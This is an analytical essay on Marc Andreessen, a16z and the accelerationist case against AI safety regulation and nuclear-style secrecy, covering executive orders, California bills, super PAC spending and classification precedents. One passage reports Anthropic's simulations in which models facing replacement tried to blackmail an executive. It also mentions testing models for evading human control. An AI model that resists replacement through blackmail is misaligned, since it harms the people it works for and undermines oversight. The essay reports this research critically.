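# Marc Andreessen and the accelerationist case against government control of AI

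## Who the accelerationists are and which government controls they oppose

Marc Andreessen is an American venture capitalist who argues that governments should leave artificial intelligence (AI) development almost entirely to private companies. He objects to nuclear-style control, in which the state treats AI as a weapons technology, classifies the research and directs a few chosen firms. He also objects to safety regulation, meaning laws that require developers to test their models, report on them, pay for the harm they cause or get a licence before release. People who hold this view are usually called accelerationists. They want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no restraint from the state.

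Andreessen first became known as a programmer for co-creating Mosaic, the 1993 browser that brought the web to a wide public. He later co-founded Netscape, which sold an early commercial browser. According to Meta, the owner of Facebook, he has been on its board since June 2008 and a general partner since July 2009 of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he founded with Ben Horowitz. He also sits on the board of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. His essays for a general audience include *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), his fullest case against safety rules.

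Andreessen has a large financial stake in how the government regulates AI. In *Why Are We Here?*, Horowitz (2026) announced that their firm, a16z, had raised over $15 billion, more than 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. He named AI and crypto as the technologies America had to win first, and warned that the country would probably lose its lead if a16z failed to push its policies in the right direction. Reuters put the firm's total assets under management at over $90 billion at the time. In August 2026 the firm announced a larger growth fund, which George and Raghuram (2026) presented in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* as help for founders who want to scale. The firm also helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums for elections, according to Johnston (2026) in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a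 hostile survey of the firm's investments.

These interests are a reason to check his factual claims, though they don't refute his arguments. They can also conflict, since a licensing regime that shut out startups would hurt a16z's portfolio but might well help Meta.

### Accelerationism and e/acc

The word "accelerationism" predates the current AI debate. Earlier accelerationists on the left and right wanted to speed up capitalism, partly to break things. Andreessen distinguished himself from them in an online conversation in early 2023, roughly transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), where he called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said that stagnation had been society's main problem since the 1970s, and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over a fixed pie. He wasn't sure whether this made him a full "effective accelerationist", but one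 of that movement's founders told him he had got it right.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among a handful of people in late-night audio chats. Its founder was Guillaume Verdon, then known only by his Twitter pseudonym, "Beff Jezos". The name e/acc mocks effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good that had become a main source of support for AI safety work. Forbes revealed Verdon's identity in December 2023. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) describes him as a former Google quantum computing engineer who co-founded Extropic, a startup designing a new kind of AI chip with about $14 million in seed funding. He wants artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area, to arrive quickly and to stay beyond the control of any single company or government.

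The founding text is Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, and it tries to derive a politics from physics. The argument runs roughly like this:

- Matter supplied with energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture and dissipate more of it. Life is one result, and evolution and intelligence are refinements of the same process.
- Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people. Capitalism moves resources to whichever of them finds the best use for energy, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
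- By a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. In symbols, dw̄/dt ∝ Var(w), where w is fitness and w̄ its average.
- Central control works by suppressing variance. It therefore slows adaptation, and a freely adapting system will outperform it in the long run.

The argument from physics is weaker than it appears, because even if the universe favours civilizations that use more energy, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help. A reader commenting on the post compared it to a doctor declining to treat a cancer because nature will recycle the patient's nutrients. The argument from variance is more serious, since it is close to the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered through a market. But Fisher's theorem describes a population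 that keeps reproducing, so it doesn't cover an experiment that ends the population. Verdon conceded in the 2023 conversation that more variance means more potential for downside as well as upside. His dispute with AI safety researchers is about whether some of that downside is permanent.

Fear of political control mattered at least as much as thermodynamics. Verdon's pseudonymous co-author, bayeslord, said in the same conversation that a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had unsettled him. He loosely paraphrased Bostrom's remedy for dangerous technology as worldwide surveillance and a world government. He thought the people who found that reasonable were gaining money and influence.

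### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and Andreessen's allies

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023, is the best-known statement of the view. Andreessen defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and listed the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints". His economic argument starts from the claim that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he argued, lasting growth must come from technology. He considered AI the most general technology, a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war. He concluded that slowing AI will cause deaths, and he called deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form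 of murder".

This argument has force as a point about opportunity cost, because people who could have lived do die when a medicine arrives five years late. But it is incomplete as a case against every form of slowing, because it includes the deaths AI would prevent and omits those it might cause. Settling the matter requires the difference between the two, and Andreessen did not estimate the deaths AI might cause. He listed "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names for what he called a demoralization campaign against technology.

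Andreessen also disagrees with the founders of e/acc about what progress is for. Beff Jezos and bayeslord said they had no particular allegiance to biological life and expected intelligence to move to other substrates. Andreessen insisted that the machines work for people and that technology may be the most pro-human thing there is.

David Sacks, a venture investor who later became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, became an ally through campaign politics, which tied him more to the administration than to accelerationist doctrine. He hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that brought in $12 million for Trump. In July 2024 he posted a list of technology figures backing Trump, including Andreessen and Horowitz, which Fortune (2024) reproduced.

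Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, starts from the history of earlier communications technologies. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), he argues that markets discover which ideas work and that officials with a stake in AI firms would end up choosing the winners. His tone is far from the manifesto's, and he accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations as sensible ways to deal with worries about AI.

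### Four meanings of "government control"

Accelerationists and their critics often argue past each other because "government control of AI" covers at least four policies:

- Classifying knowledge. The state makes it a crime to share certain research. The standard example is the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.
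- Licensing or testing models. The state examines a model before release, and under a licensing rule it can refuse permission. Trump's order of June 2026 is an example of testing without licensing: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for early government access to frontier models, the most capable of their time, and disclaims any mandatory licence.
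- Restricting who may receive models. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued an export rule that required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for close allies. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.
- Owning or commandeering the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public should own half of the large AI companies. Thierer also cites reports that senior Trump officials discussed federal stakes or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

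A person can consistently oppose one of these controls and accept another, because each does a different kind of damage. Classification restricts everyone who does research, including professors who will never sell a product. Licensing hurts small firms most, because they can't spread the cost of lawyers and delay over large revenues. Export restrictions leave domestic developers free to build, so someone whose main fear is China may welcome them. Someone who wants open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, has good reason to object. Public ownership need not slow research, and Thierer objects to it over competition and political favour.

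Opposition to a control can also depend on who imposes it. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) points out that binding rules would have to come from Congress. Someone who opposes rule by executive order could support a statute with the same content.

In December 2023, Horowitz (2023) wrote in *Politics and the Future* that AI should behave within the law "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". He was reacting to an order that counted FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are the arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model. On this view, the state may punish what people do with AI but should not regulate how anyone builds it.

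### Biden's order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two weeks after the manifesto appeared. Most of it instructed federal agencies, and AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government. The part that angered a16z was section 4.2, which used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to demand information from companies.

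The text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a powerful "dual-use" model. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until official testing guidance existed, the company had to report the results of any tests it had run on whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws, replicate itself or do similar things.

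Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, though in practice it would take longer. No model on the market in October 2023 was known to have used that much computation.

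Biden's executive order on AI did not require a licence to train or release a model, set a score that models had to reach, classify research or forbid the release of open weights. Of these four kinds of control, it came closest to testing, but its testing provisions mostly asked companies to disclose information.

Accelerationists could still point to provisions that might have expanded the order's reach. The Commerce Secretary was to update the technical thresholds regularly and could have lowered them. Another clause directed agencies to take steps toward making AI security guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. These provisions are fair grounds for worrying about a second order, but they don't make the first one a licensing regime.

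Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the tasks in his June 2026 order resemble tasks in the order he rescinded.

### The endorsement of Trump in July 2024

In his December 2023 post, Horowitz announced that a16z would get involved in politics for the first time and described its partners as non-partisan, one-issue voters. He and Andreessen repeated the promise on 5 July 2024 in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They called bad government policy the number one threat to Little Tech, their name for startups as opposed to the largest technology companies. They blamed regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to serve the established firms they are meant to restrain. Eleven days later, in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden*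 (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the two men said they would vote for Trump.

*Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) groups the founders' reasons for the endorsement into taxes, AI and crypto. Biden's Treasury had proposed a 25% annual tax on unrealized capital gains for people worth more than $100 million, which Andreessen called the "final straw". A founder whose shares rose on paper in a funding round would owe cash on the gain, and would have to keep selling pieces of the company to pay. Andreessen and Horowitz also accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of trying to crush the crypto industry case by case without clear rules.

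Andreessen said Biden's executive order on AI would create an "OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few firms able to comply. He also said Biden officials had talked about classifying areas of mathematics as secret. The order's text gives little support to the cartel charge. Its reporting requirement applied only above a level of computing power that almost no startup could afford, so the direct burden fell on the firms Andreessen expected the order to protect.

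AI was one of three grievances, and he did not describe it as the decisive one. The firm's political spending also favored crypto over AI. Karpf (2024) counted nearly $50 million from a16z to political action committees (PACs) between December 2023 and July 2024, most of it to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main PAC. The two founders also gave personally, and Fortune (2024) reported that they ranked among the ten biggest donors of the election cycle.

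Mike Masnick gives a less flattering explanation in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), which is that they wanted access. On the podcast they complained that Biden would not meet them and that the head of the securities regulator had turned down at least half a dozen requests, although they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary. Trump had given them a three-hour dinner at his golf club. They are plainly resentful in the recording, but Masnick goes too far when he says that policy was never the real complaint, because Horowitz had put the objection to regulating mathematics and FLOPs in writing seven months before that dinner.

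They left believing they had confirmed Trump's AI policy with him. The platform promised to repeal Biden's order and support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". According to Horowitz, Trump also told them that AI was very scary but that America had to win, because a Chinese victory would make for a very bad world. That position left room for government control, since a president who finds AI both frightening and vital to national power has two reasons to control it. Horowitz thought Trump's view was sounder than the Biden White House's. He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour, and said that government should regulate problems when they start to happen.

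## The case against safety regulation

Horowitz's view that government should wait for problems before regulating them matches an argument Andreessen (2023) had already made in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on a16z's website on 6 June 2023. The essay addresses five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, make inequality crippling, and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepted only the last, but he ranked the danger that China might win the race to build AI above all five.

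### Whether AI can be a threat in itself

Andreessen called the fear of extinction a category error, meaning that it treats AI as if it were a living thing. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, he argued, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals," he wrote, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also called the fear unscientific, asking what hypothesis anyone could test, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were getting into a danger zone.

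But a system doesn't have to be alive, or want anything, to work against the people using it. A chess program, for example, has no desire to win but will still take your queen. Developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce a measured error or raise a score, and nobody specifies the methods the finished model will use to do well. Evolution produces goal-directed behaviour, and training may too. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from a fellow venture investor, complains that Andreessen's sentence about wanting is his only argument on the issue itself, and that he otherwise psychoanalyses the people who are worried. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor a few pages before insisting that AI is only code.

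Experiments have since tested part of this. In June 2025 Anthropic reported on simulations in which it gave models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. When the models learned that an executive planned to replace them, many tried to blackmail him. Explicit instructions against blackmail made it less common but did not stop it. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. They do answer Andreessen's question about testable hypotheses, because people can measure whether a model breaks an instruction under pressure. His doubts are more convincing when applied to the further assumptions needed to predict extinction, about how capable models will become and whether developers can correct them in time.

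### Speech, jobs and inequality

Andreessen treated the fear that AI will ruin society as a demand for censorship. He granted that every country bans some content and that almost everyone supports banning child pornography and incitement to violence. But he concluded from the fights over social media that once a platform has a system for removing the worst material, officials and activists never stop pressing for it to cover more. He expected AI to become the "control layer for everything in the world", so he thought the fight over what it is allowed to generate would matter far more than those over social media.

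Andreessen's warning is fair when applied to rules on content, but it has much less to do with a rule that developers must test whether a model helps people make a pathogen. He linked the two by treating "AI alignment" as a name for speech control, although researchers commonly use the term for the problem of getting a system to do what its developers intend. If AI does become the control layer for everything, the few companies that train the leading models will hold much of the power he fears, with or without government backing.

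Andreessen said the fear that AI will cause mass unemployment rests on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argued that machines raise output per worker, so prices fall. Customers spend what they save on other things, and businesses hire people to make them. Wages also rise, because employers compete for workers who now produce more. He pointed out that people had predicted mass unemployment from outsourcing in the 2000s and from automation in the 2010s, and that by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever.

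The argument works as long as people do the new jobs. If an AI can do a task equally well, no employer has a reason to pay a person more than the AI costs, so the most a person can earn from that task falls as the AI gets cheaper. Andreessen argued that if machines replaced all existing labour, prices would drop to virtually zero and spending power would soar, but he didn't explain where people would get the income to buy even cheap goods once wages had gone. He could have said that computing power will stay scarce, so it will be most profitable to keep machines on their most valuable work and leave the rest to people. That may well be true for a long time, but it depends on how much computing power there is and can't be inferred from the history of the mechanical loom.

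Andreessen answered the fear of inequality by saying that a technology's owners get rich by selling it to everyone. His example was Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car, used the money to build cheaper cars, and made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. The example supports his claim that a technology can spread to a mass market, but Musk's fortune shows that wealth can concentrate at the top while it does. Andreessen blamed inequality instead on housing, education and health care, where he thinks government intervention keeps new technology out.

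### Misuse, China and the 2023 proposals

Andreessen agreed that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but he considered a ban futile because the knowledge is already everywhere. He proposed that the authorities enforce existing laws, which forbid hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank or making a bioweapon. He also argued that governments should use AI for defence and that engineers should build systems, such as cryptographic signatures, that let people check whether a video is real.

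Existing law works well when there is someone to punish and something to repair, but after a biological attack there may be neither. Andreessen said that preventing such crimes should come first, which means relying mostly on defence. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm's later plan for Congress, goes further and argues that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. But attackers can have the advantage even when both sides have the same tools. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, while a defender has to patch them all, and a vaccine can take months to reach people after a new virus begins to spread. The same part of the roadmap also warns that AI could let many more groups attack critical infrastructure in ways that only the most sophisticated states and criminals can manage today, which seems to be a new risk.

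Andreessen thought the gravest danger was that China would achieve global dominance in AI. He said its Communist Party saw the technology as a means of controlling the population and meant to spread it abroad along with its 5G networks and loans. Supporters of regulation have to take this seriously, because a rule that binds only American companies does give Chinese companies time. But a few weeks of testing would give them far less time than a ban, and he spent much of the essay arguing against a ban. His argument also depends on his dismissal of extinction risk, because if companies can't control what they build, the winner of the race will be the first to have an accident.

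He closed the essay with five proposals:

- Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but government should not shield them from competition.
- Startups should be free to do the same, and should get no government assistance.
- Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers whatsoever.
- Governments and companies should work together to use AI for defence, and against older problems such as malnutrition and disease.
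- The West should use its companies, scientists and governments to make its AI dominant everywhere, including inside China.

The third and fifth proposals are in tension, since a Chinese company can download an open-weight American model as easily as anyone else. Andreessen could reply that this is a kind of dominance, because the Chinese company would be building on American work. The rule against helping startups did not last. In March 2025, *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) recommended that the federal government create a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give startups and researchers computing power and data.

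In June 2026 Andreessen said that artificial general intelligence had already arrived. If he is right, that strengthens some of his 2023 premises and weakens others. He can point out that it arrived without causing human extinction, and the race with China matters more if so much is at stake. But the comparison with a toaster looks much weaker, and so does the reliance on existing law. Criminal law usually requires that a person intended the harm or was reckless about it, and a system that can do any office job can cause harm that no person planned.

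According to the summary of a16z's podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), Andreessen thinks utopians and doomers both expect change too soon, because a world of eight billion people is messy. This is a sensible point about how quickly businesses adopt a technology, but it is less reassuring about a model that escapes control, which could do damage long before most of the world had adopted it.

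### Baptists, bootleggers and the thresholds in California's bills

Andreessen also attributed support for AI safety rules to two groups that economists call "Baptists and bootleggers". The names come from the groups that gained from Prohibition in the 1920s, Baptists who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society and bootleggers who made fortunes selling it illegally. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI poses an existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out startups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they had with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed that law after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger.

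Fortune (2023) found that many experts broadly agree with Andreessen's account of Dodd-Frank, but noted that the 2023 banking crisis exposed weaknesses in regional banks rather than the largest ones. The growth of the big banks also doesn't show that the law caused it. More importantly, a rule can profit a bootlegger and still prevent a disaster. Andreessen accepted this in principle and said that he would judge the arguments on their merits. He then called AI risk a cult and said that salaried AI safety researchers were "paid to be doomers". Jacobs objected in his notes that if a salary is a reason to discount what someone says about AI, so is a large investment fund.

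The theory predicts that the largest developers will push for regulation and their smaller rivals will resist it. In practice, the large developers have split. Anthropic has paid to support stronger safeguards, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given heavily to the same campaign for light regulation as Andreessen. Anthropic's spending could fit either the self-interested bootlegger or the sincere Baptist, but Brockman's donations fit the theory poorly.

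In their 2024 agenda for startups, Andreessen and Horowitz argued more broadly that dominant companies all begin as startups and, once on top, try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" through regulatory capture.

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. a16z campaigned against it. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it as a bare minimum, arguing that the risks were serious enough that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies' voluntary promises. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and so might miss smaller ones that were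 just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which reserves its strictest requirements for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The simple version of the claim that regulation favours large firms fails here, as it did for Biden's order, because a startup that spent $5 million training a model would have had no obligations under either text. Startups could still have been harmed indirectly. Many of them build on open-weight models trained by bigger companies, and a company that might be held responsible for what strangers do with a downloaded model has a reason to stop releasing it. That risk is real and is an argument for treating open releases carefully, but it doesn't show that the bills would have created a cartel.

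The firm's own proposals also undercut the broader claim. Ramaswamy and colleagues pointed out that some startups have no lawyer on staff, so even a reporting requirement threatens their ability to compete. But a16z exempted less powerful models when it designed its own disclosure rule. If that exemption is enough to protect startups, a similar one can protect them under California's rule.

### Regulating use instead of development

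a16z's alternative is usually put as "regulate use, not development". Ramaswamy and colleagues explained it by comparison with computers. No law dictates how to build one, but the law does forbid using one to hurt someone. They wanted the government to enforce the laws it already has on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust, and to fill any gaps it finds.

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to imitate the voice of a company's finance director and persuades a clerk to send him $200,000. Under a use rule, prosecutors charge him with fraud, just as they would if he had done the voice himself. The company that made the tool is not liable unless it took part or broke some other law. A developer duty would apply to that company before anyone made the call. The company might have to test how easily the tool copies a stranger's voice, ask for proof that the speaker agreed, and keep records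 for a regulator. If it skipped the test, the regulator could fine it even if nobody had lost money.

The use rule holds the fraudster responsible and places no burden on honest developers. It does little for the victim if the fraudster is abroad, has spent the money, or is never found. A developer duty could stop a thousand such calls with one change to the tool, but it would burden every honest customer, and the fraudster may simply switch to an open-weight model with no safeguards. The use rule is at least reasonable for ordinary fraud, because the losses are limited and courts can sometimes recover them. The case for it weakens as the harm gets larger and harder to undo. The comparison with computers also fails for such harms. Governments regulate how companies develop aircraft and medicines because punishing someone after a crash or a poisoning comes too late.

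The firm's roadmap for Congress doesn't follow the slogan all the way. It accepts more regulation than Andreessen's essay would suggest:

- Criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should apply to AI, and agencies should get the money, staff and expertise to enforce it.
- Children under 13 should not use AI services without a parent's consent. Providers should give parents of older minors controls over use, and should have procedures for users who talk about suicide.
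- The developer of a powerful base model should disclose who built it, when it came out, what period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and terms.
- A federal office could test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, or evading human control.

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen dismissed the idea that AI would develop a mind of its own as a "superstitious handwave", but his firm, a16z, now suggests that the government measure whether models can evade human control. a16z still rejects state rules on how companies develop models, blanket bans on minors, and disclosure of trade secrets or weights. It also opposes disclosures that burden startups without helping consumers choose. Its list of facts to disclose omits the results of safety tests, which outsiders would need most to judge whether a model is dangerous.

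### Preemption and the 2026 midterms

The roadmap would have Congress regulate the development of models and leave the states to police harmful uses within their borders. Federal law would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. Supporters argue that models cross state lines as soon as anyone releases them, and that a small company can't follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents argue that Congress may displace the state laws and put little in their place. Anthropic took the opponents' view in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes freezing state progress "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026).

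In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order can't preempt those laws by itself. The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. He instead attacked the AI industry's campaign money and won his state Senate race, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

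Much of that money came through Leading the Future, the super PAC that a16z helped launch in August 2025. In November 2026 it was still campaigning for light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each. By April the group and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

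Its biggest fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district that June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Public First, the network that Anthropic backs, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the super PACs were changing tactics by late October in response to a backlash from both parties. In the general election, Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

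*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million over the whole election cycle, most of it before November. The crypto industry spent more than twice as much. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looks at the two industries together and reports that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called.

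These results don't show that voters wanted safety regulation. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those backed by the side that wants stronger safeguards. Stan also noted that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night, which suggests that many of them were angrier about data centres near their homes than about who should write the industry's rules.

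## The case against nuclear-style secrecy

Unlike his arguments against safety rules, Andreessen's case against nuclear-style control depends at least partly on what officials told him. He and Horowitz say that White House staff told them in the spring of 2024 that the government could classify the mathematics behind AI, as it had once classified nuclear physics.

### What the two investors say they heard

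They have told the story several times, and the details vary:

- In July 2024, on their endorsement podcast, they said they had warned officials that regulating the technology instead of its uses might mean banning some higher mathematics. Andreessen called his account of the answer "verbatim", as Hetzner reported. The official told them that the government had made whole areas of physics secret and would do the same to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".
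- In November 2024, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials planned to have two or three large companies under complete government control. In the exchange quoted by Inside Analysis, they told him "don't even start startups", because they would not permit any to succeed.
- In December 2024, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had said "flat out" not to fund AI startups, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). In this version, they said they would classify the mathematics if they decided they needed to.
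- In February 2026, Horowitz gave his own version to AWG, in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He had argued that AI is mathematics, so restricting models outlaws either some mathematics or too much of it. One official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and cited the nuclear physics of the 1940s.

Andreessen made the claim in public within months of the meetings, so he didn't make it up after the election. Horowitz supports his account, but he is Andreessen's business partner and was speaking almost two years later. An official probably did say something like this. But the investors raised the subject of mathematics themselves, and in Horowitz's version the official claimed only that the government had the power. Andreessen's July version adds an intention to use it. None of the four accounts names the official, and the wording varies too much between them to rely on the word "verbatim".

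The claim about two or three protected companies is more doubtful. When Weiss put it to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he said, "I don't think it's true." According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, Altman had been in meetings with the administration and other AI companies, and nobody had proposed limiting AI development to a few firms that would have to obey the government. He also doubted the administration was competent enough to do it. Altman can't speak for meetings he didn't attend, and he had a reason to deny a plan that would have favoured his company. But OpenAI would almost certainly have been one of the chosen firms, and officials could hardly have carried out the plan without telling it.

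Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times in March 2025 that he had met Andreessen once. He didn't describe the conversation in detail, but pointed to what the administration had done to encourage competition. In July 2024 the Commerce Department published a report advising against restrictions on open-weight models for the time being. That is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to end AI startups, although Andreessen has said the plan was partly for a second term.

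Officials may have made a forecast that the investors heard as a threat. Many people in 2024 expected the cost of training to leave only a few companies at the frontier, and someone who believed that might tell an investor not to bother with startups. Horowitz supports this reading in the podcast passage quoted by Techdirt, where he describes a belief about the market. He complained that the White House thought it knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". But Andreessen told Rogan that officials refused to permit competitors, which this reading can't explain unless he misremembered or exaggerated. Without notes or a witness from the other side, nobody can settle whether officials made a forecast or a threat, and none of the accounts shows that the administration adopted a plan.

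### What the government classified after 1940

The remark about physics was partly right. In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces nuclear secrecy back to the physicists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, began asking colleagues in 1939 to hold back papers on nuclear fission. In 1940 a committee led by the physicist Gregory Breit began screening such papers before journals printed them. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, then put research on plutonium, chain reactions and uranium enrichment under military secrecy. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, took this as a sign that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

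Much of this research became public again fairly quickly. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, the US Army released the Smyth Report, a general account of the physics and how the project had worked. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build reactors, and at a conference in Geneva the following year the United States released a large amount of reactor data. Weapon designs and much of the technology for enriching uranium stayed secret. University physicists went on studying the nucleus throughout.

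The physics of matter at the temperatures and pressures inside a hydrogen bomb is the best example of a field that really was kept secret. That secrecy also hurt a small Michigan company, KMS Industries. Around 1970 KMS wanted to develop fusion power using lasers, and the Atomic Energy Commission treated its ideas as nuclear secrets even though the company was paying for the work. KMS could continue only on terms it negotiated with the commission. a16z fears something similar for AI startups, and KMS would have been a better example for Andreessen than the vanished branches of physics.

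Horowitz has wondered whether classification hid a discovery that would have led to solutions to today's unsolved problems. He says fundamental physics has made little progress since the era of Einstein and John von Neumann, who died in 1955 and 1957. But in the 1960s, physicists published the theory of quarks and predicted the Higgs boson. American classification also couldn't stop physicists in Europe, Japan or the Soviet Union from making the same discovery, so all of them would have had to miss it for seventy years.

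### Born secret and the Progressive case

Most government secrets are secret because an official decided to classify them. Under the born secret doctrine, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret without any such decision. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the doctrine covers even a bomb design that a student works out alone from library books. Anyone who shares such information intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so, can go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to share it.

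In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used interviews and public sources. The government conceded that the science was public but argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed "in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some reluctance, temporarily blocked publication. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared that November. No higher court ever decided whether the born secret doctrine is compatible with freedom of speech.

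The case supports accelerationists on one point, because a determined amateur got close to the country's most closely guarded secret and the government could not keep him quiet for a year. It also shows the harm in a doctrine that lets the state silence someone who has stolen nothing. But it doesn't show that the secrecy was worthless. Morland could explain the principle of the bomb, but a country that wanted to build one still needed years of engineering and the material.

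### Cryptography, the closest precedent for mathematics

The United States has tried to control mathematics before. In the 1970s university researchers began publishing papers on cryptography, the design of codes, a field in which governments had until then done most of the work. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codebreaking agency, warned an engineering society that presenting such papers to foreigners might break the law on arms exports. The next year the patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his cipher device secret. The office withdrew the order within months, after his university protested.

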